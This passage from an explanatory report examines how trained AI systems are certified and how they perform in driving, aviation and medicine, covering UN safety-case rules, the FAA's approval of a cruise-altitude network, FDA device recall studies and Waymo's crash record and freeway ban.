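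The draft set no numerical performance limits. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Still, Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a clause under which a safety case counts as robust only if the tests give "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions". The manufacturer has to explain how it measures coverage and what target it has set. Miles driven are evidence, since real-road testing is one of the three required kinds, and Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far in concluding that they are not. But a high mileage would not be enough without an account of the situations it included.

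The system must drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful" human driver. This is a higher standard than matching the average crash rate, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, but it leaves much to interpretation. Suppose a person steps into the road 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 60 km/h. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 34 metres to stop, so an automated car that hit the person would have driven less safely than that driver. A driver who takes two seconds to react needs 51 metres and would hit the person too. Whether the crash counts against the system therefore depends on which reaction time the manufacturer chooses for the human driver.

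In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance on this point, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Manufacturers would explain how they apply the benchmark, either by modelling a reference driver or by defining good driving behaviour. A later version adds that no single approach is presumed better, GlobalAutoRegs reports. That flexibility helps manufacturers with very different systems, but it could lead authorities to different conclusions about similar cars.

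Regulation No. 185 will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object within six months of a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July. The parallel regulation does not change US law automatically. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, or to say in writing why it can't. Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not write the UN text into its regulations, though the text might still influence what US regulators expect.

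### Driving models that follow instructions

A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into driving commands, often with an explanation in words. A passenger might tell a car with such a model to overtake or reverse, so its safety case has to cover what people say as well as what is on the road.

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a partial safety case for SimLingo, a VLA model that drives with a camera in a simulator. They started with the hazard analysis that carmakers normally use and listed nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. For each, they worked out what could happen if the car obeyed a dangerous instruction. They also added the expected result of a safe instruction, which ordinary hazard analysis leaves out.

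From this they wrote two argument templates, one for the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it carries out safe ones. Both are needed, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first claim but would also refuse to stop when a passenger had seen a danger.

The instruction "Reverse" is harmless in an empty car park but could kill a child standing behind the car, so testers have to judge each instruction together with its scene. Testing 20 wordings in each of the nine situations, across the 360 combinations of weather, light, distance and pedestrian used earlier for the braking system, would produce 64,800 cases to label, and passengers could still use a wording that wasn't tested.

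Yu and colleagues don't yet cover ambiguous or deliberately misleading instructions, which are probably among the hardest cases, and leave them for later work. Their method searches the system's existing documents and outputs for evidence, so it can show that a test is missing but can't replace that test. The UN's experts are also still discussing end-to-end systems, in which one model handles everything from sensor data to driving commands. GlobalAutoRegs lists these systems on the agenda for the experts' meeting on 7 to 11 December 2026.

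Lee and colleagues identify further problems with large general models. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training, so they can't list all the necessary claims in advance. Some tasks have no agreed correct answer, so developers have to argue that the system is no worse than what it replaces, which may never have been certified.

### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

People who write a safety case know from the start which conclusion they need, and this can lead them to collect supporting evidence and overlook the rest. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. BAE Systems, which prepared the case, had left 40% of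 the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that analysts should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

Supporters of safety cases have adopted part of this advice by writing doubts, called defeaters, into the argument. For the braking system, a defeater might be "the detector may rely on zebra stripes". The team must answer it with evidence, such as a test of the same people on plain asphalt, or leave it in the case as an open doubt. Paul and colleagues cite work that used defeaters in arguments for three machine-learning systems. A team will still tend to write down doubts it can answer, so the method works better when a separate team writes them. Researchers have also started using language models to suggest defeaters.

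### Measuring confidence in the whole argument

Even an honest safety case doesn't produce a reliable figure for how likely its conclusion is to be true. Suppose a top-level claim depends on ten supporting claims, and the assessor is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all ten are true is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If a case for approval depends on ten claims, each 95% likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if the claims could only be false together, because of one shared mistake, and 50% if no two could be false at once. The assessor rarely knows how the doubts about the claims are related, and the calculation leaves out any supporting claim that nobody thought to include.

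In 2017, the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in a case and showed that these methods could give implausible results. Assessors should therefore not accept a case just because a program gives it a score of 97%. They can use numbers for single pieces of evidence, such as the bound from 3,000 encounters, and read the argument that connects the evidence to judge whether it is sound.

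### Assessors who depend on the manufacturer

That judgement is worth little if the assessor relies on the manufacturer for information, expertise or income. Under the UN rules, the manufacturer proposes how to measure test coverage and define a careful driver, and it produces most of the evidence. The company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod, but the review found that it signed off the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

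Independent review is therefore convincing only if the reviewers do some of the work themselves. Sidley reports that the UN draft lets authorities demand demonstrations, audits or additional tests. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties verify that the evidence is authentic and check whether safeguards remain effective. For the braking system, an assessor could choose the streets for some of the 3,000 encounters and keep the images from the developers until the model is final. This costs more than reading a report, and authorities would need staff who understand trained models well enough to choose revealing tests.

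### Keeping the case up to date

Lee and colleagues also want developers to update the safety case with results from testing and use, and an independent registry to keep every approved version. Updating should include withdrawing claims that turn out to be false. Suppose cars in service meet 1,000 people in reflective clothing and miss four of them. If the claimed miss rate of 0.1% held for people dressed this way, the chance of four or more misses would be only 2%. The manufacturer should then investigate, and limit or withdraw the claim unless it finds another explanation. Such a result is harder to explain away if the safety case stated beforehand how many misses would be too many.

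A clear structure also shows what a change affects. If the manufacturer retrains the network, it has to repeat the 3,000 encounters, but the brake tests remain valid. If it fits weaker brakes, the detector's results are still valid, but half a second may no longer be fast enough.

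## Which trained systems have been approved, and how have they performed?

Aviation authorities have accepted very few trained systems, and only for minor tasks. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that use AI. Driverless taxis carry passengers in American cities, although no federal agency has approved the way they drive.

### A network that suggests cruising altitudes

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best cruising altitude to a pilot. Calculating that altitude conventionally takes a lot of computing, so Collins replaced the calculation with a small neural network. In *Certifying the Future*, Evans (2025) quotes Kyle Ford, a Collins engineer, who said the goal was to test the route to certification and that the function was not a new capability. Collins worked on it with the FAA for more than a year.

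The network only advises the pilot, who always decides whether to follow it. A poor suggestion would probably waste fuel rather than endanger anyone, and the function is rated level D, which corresponds to minor failures. Collins and the FAA could therefore work out what evidence a neural network needs without putting passengers at much risk.

They used the FAA's issue paper process, in which the agency and a manufacturer settle how a novel feature can comply with existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the white paper that the company submitted. It covered the network's design, intended use and operating conditions, how Collins had collected and selected the training data, and which tools and settings it had used in training. It also gave test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

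The FAA agreed that evidence of this kind could show compliance, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper that applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The agency did not relax the assurance level for the network, even though it was only one part of a larger piece of software. The network had to meet the same safety benchmarks as conventional software doing the same job.

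The agreement is a useful precedent, but it covers a fairly easy case. A conventional algorithm can calculate the right altitude for any flight, so engineers can check as many of the network's answers as they like. No such algorithm exists for finding pedestrians in photographs. DO-178C also doesn't require structural coverage at level D, so Collins and the FAA did not have to decide what should replace structural coverage for a neural network. The draft standard ED-324 would allow trained components one level higher.

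An agreed means of compliance sets out what the manufacturer has to show, but it is not a finding that the product complies. Neither Ford nor Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the function in service, so we can't judge from their accounts how well it performs there.

### PilotEye's missed dates

PilotEye, a more demanding product, uses a camera on a small aeroplane and a neural network to detect gliders, birds, drones and other traffic that may not broadcast its position, sometimes from only a few pixels. Daedalean, which also built the runway-landing aid, developed PilotEye with the American avionics maker Avidyne and applied for approval in December 2021. The companies want a level C rating.

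Daedalean originally planned to have the system certified in 2023. *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* (Warwick, 2024) gave the target as the end of 2024 or early 2025. A later promotional article, AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, gave it as the end of 2025.

*Daedalean PilotEye*, an article in the magazine of the American pilots' association AOPA, reports that PilotEye had passed two of four audits and that the third was due to start in summer 2025. Such audits normally cover planning, development, verification and a final review in turn. If PilotEye's audits followed this order, the authorities had not yet finished examining its test evidence.

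Destinus, a Dutch maker of unmanned aircraft, has since completed its purchase of Daedalean for about $225 million, Aerospace Testing International reported in January 2026. Destinus says that work on civil aviation will continue, but Daedalean's former chief executive now oversees its military programmes. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, September 2026) still included PilotEye among AI products for small aircraft. PilotEye appears to remain uncertified five years after the application.

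It is hard to say how much of the delay is due to the authorities. Daedalean's then chief executive told AOPA that nobody had tried the new certification concepts in practice before this project, and that the FAA and EASA were following each other's progress so that their requirements would match. That should save work for later applicants, but it slows the first one. The dates were also the company's own forecasts and may have been too optimistic.

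### More than 1,600 medical devices

The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports that this was up from 1,451 a year earlier and that none of the devices used generative AI. The FDA cautions that the list is not comprehensive, because the agency finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

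About three-quarters of the AI medical devices the FDA has authorized are in radiology. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) suggests this is partly because radiologists already had digital images in standard formats and systems that deliver scans to the person who reads them.

The FDA has authorised many AI devices whose public records include no clinical performance study. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the records of all 903 AI devices the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024. The records included a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%), a statement that none had taken place for 218 (24%), and no information either way for 180 (20%). Only 12 devices (1.3%) had a reported randomised trial. Most of the 505 studies gave no separate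 results for men and women or for different age groups, so a hospital could not tell whether a device worked equally well for all its patients.

The main reason is that 877 of the 903 devices went through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This does not always require a new clinical study. The older device may not have had one either, so a gap in the evidence can pass from one product to the next.

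Even when a clinical study exists, it usually measures accuracy rather than whether patients do better. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials of every device authorised by 5 December 2025. They found trials for 34 devices, and only three of those devices had a trial that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers found trials only through links in the FDA's summaries. But even if they missed nine-tenths of the trials, only about a quarter of the devices would have one.

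### Recalls soon after clearance

A recall is one of the few public signs that an authorised device has gone wrong. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), in 182 events. Of these events, 109 involved wrong diagnoses or measurements, and 44 involved devices that worked slowly or stopped working.

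Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because many AI devices, such as those cleared in 2023, were too new to have had a late recall by November 2024.

To allow for the devices' different ages, the researchers also estimated the share that remain free of recalls over time. It was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. About 3.4% of devices have their first recall in the first year, compared with roughly 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. The risk is therefore highest in the first year, when a device is first used with patients and equipment that its developers did not choose.

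Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later found a weaker link, using the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had examined. The last column of the table gives its estimate for a typical device, a radiology product that combines software with hardware and has no reported safety problems.

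| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated recall risk in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% |
| None conducted | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% |

Devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one in the raw counts, but their estimated risk of recall is only about a third higher. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 13% for devices with a study.

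Part of the difference comes from the type of product. Manufacturers recalled 12% of the devices that included hardware, but only 2% of those that were purely software. Ren and colleagues also adjusted for safety problems reported after sale. If poor testing leads to such problems and the problems lead to recalls, this adjustment hides some of the effect of poor testing. The two studies make it plausible that clinical testing prevents recalls, but neither can show how many it prevents.

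### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Like other carmakers, makers of driverless cars in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal standards that mainly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. Unlike the new UN rules, federal law does not require a safety case for the driving software. States can set conditions for using driverless cars on their roads.

Waymo, the country's best-known driverless taxi service, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo did the analysis itself and has an interest in the result.

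Chance is not a plausible explanation for a difference this large. At the national injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about 200 injuries over the same distance. An 82% reduction would leave about 37. Random variation in a count of that size would put the true reduction somewhere between about 75% and 87%. (Waymo counted crashes rather than injuries, so this is only a rough guide.)

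The choice of human drivers matters more. They have to drive on similar streets, at similar times and in similar weather, and the analysts have to allow for minor crashes that people never report. A poor comparison could exaggerate the benefit. But an 82% reduction means the human drivers crashed more than five times as often, so the comparison would have to overstate their crash rate by that much to account for the whole benefit.

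The record is much less informative about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 270 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless car would have to drive about that far without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

Crash totals also leave out some dangerous behaviour. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted, so these events would not have added to its count of injury crashes. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

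By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

The ban is consistent with the crash analysis, because a car can be much safer than a person on average and still handle a rare situation badly. If Waymo's cars met a closed freeway once every million miles, the whole record would contain only about 270 encounters. California's restriction was reasonable because it removed the situation the cars had handled badly and let the city service, for which the evidence is strongest, continue.

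### Judging certification by its results

These records can't show whether certification makes trained systems safer, because the approved systems mostly do jobs in which a failure is unlikely to kill anyone or a person makes the final decision. Collins chose its cruise-level function for that reason. Of the 903 medical devices, only two went through premarket approval, the FDA's route for the highest-risk products. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* predicts that manufacturers will continue with narrow functions that they can verify thoroughly. If such systems cause little harm, the choice of task may explain that as well as the quality of the assessment does.

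A fair test of certification would compare certified and uncertified systems that do the same work in the same conditions, but almost no such pairs exist. Manufacturers can't normally sell a medical device in the United States without authorisation, and the FDA's recall figures don't cover software outside its device rules. On American roads, Waymo has no federally approved rival. Its good record doesn't show that prior approval is unnecessary, because Uber's test car also lacked prior approval when it killed a pedestrian in 2018.

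Incident reporting is too uneven for a lack of reports to be good evidence that a device works well. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of problem reports and the safety notices published by regulators in 18 European countries. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found no report in either source, though some reports may have used a different product name.

A manufacturer with more recalls does not necessarily make worse devices. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Larger companies may also sell more units and keep better records of complaints, and so find more faults. A regulator that ranked manufacturers by their number of recalls could therefore penalise those that look hardest for faults.

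### The cost of delay

Many developers complain that slow approval keeps useful safety equipment from people who need it. Pouyan Golshani, the radiologist who founded GigHz, says of medicine that "delaying something useful has a cost, too." Jon Damush, who heads the avionics company uAvionix, argued on the panel that Evans describes that certification can't keep up with technology if it depends on physical tests. He wants authorities to accept more evidence from simulation.

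The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) adds that authorities should not hold AI to higher safety requirements than conventional systems with the same risk. The principle is fair, and the Collins agreement is consistent with it. But AI may need different evidence to meet the same requirements, since code coverage shows almost nothing about a neural network.

The complaint is a strong one. If Waymo's figure is right, its cars would have 18 injury crashes on trips where human drivers have 100. If those 100 crashes happen in a year, delaying the switch by a year would mean 82 avoidable crashes. But an authority has to make its first decision before such a record exists, when it can't know whether a car will perform like Waymo's or like Uber's 2018 car.

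Invented figures show what the decision depends on. Suppose a new driving system has an 80% chance of preventing 100 injuries a year and a 20% chance of causing 200. The authority can release it everywhere at once, or first allow a tenth of the fleet for a year and learn which kind of system it is. If the system is good, the trial gives up 90 prevented injuries. If it is bad, the trial limits the damage to 20 injuries, while full release causes 200 a year until someone withdraws the system. With $T$ as the number of years before that happens, the trial is the better choice if

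$$0.2\,(200T - 20) > 0.8 \times 90, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T > 1.9$$

Early release is therefore defensible, but only if monitoring would expose a bad system within about two years. The limit would be shorter for a less promising system or one that could do more harm.

Among AI devices that manufacturers recalled, the median time from authorisation to recall was 15 months. This excludes faulty devices that have not yet been recalled, so the typical delay may be longer.

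The FDA is considering a similar trade-off for medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asked in August whether it should accept more uncertainty about these devices before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This would go further than PCCPs, which still require tests before each update. It would be reasonable only if the reporting of problems were much better than it is now.

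Much of the delay could also be avoided without lowering the standard of evidence. Wes Ryan, who certified new technology at the FAA for 20 years and chaired the panel, favours starting with small, concrete cases that the agency can learn from. The next company that wants to certify an advisory network at level D can build on the Collins agreement. PilotEye's successors should benefit in the same way, if the FAA and EASA finish their work on it and publish what they required.
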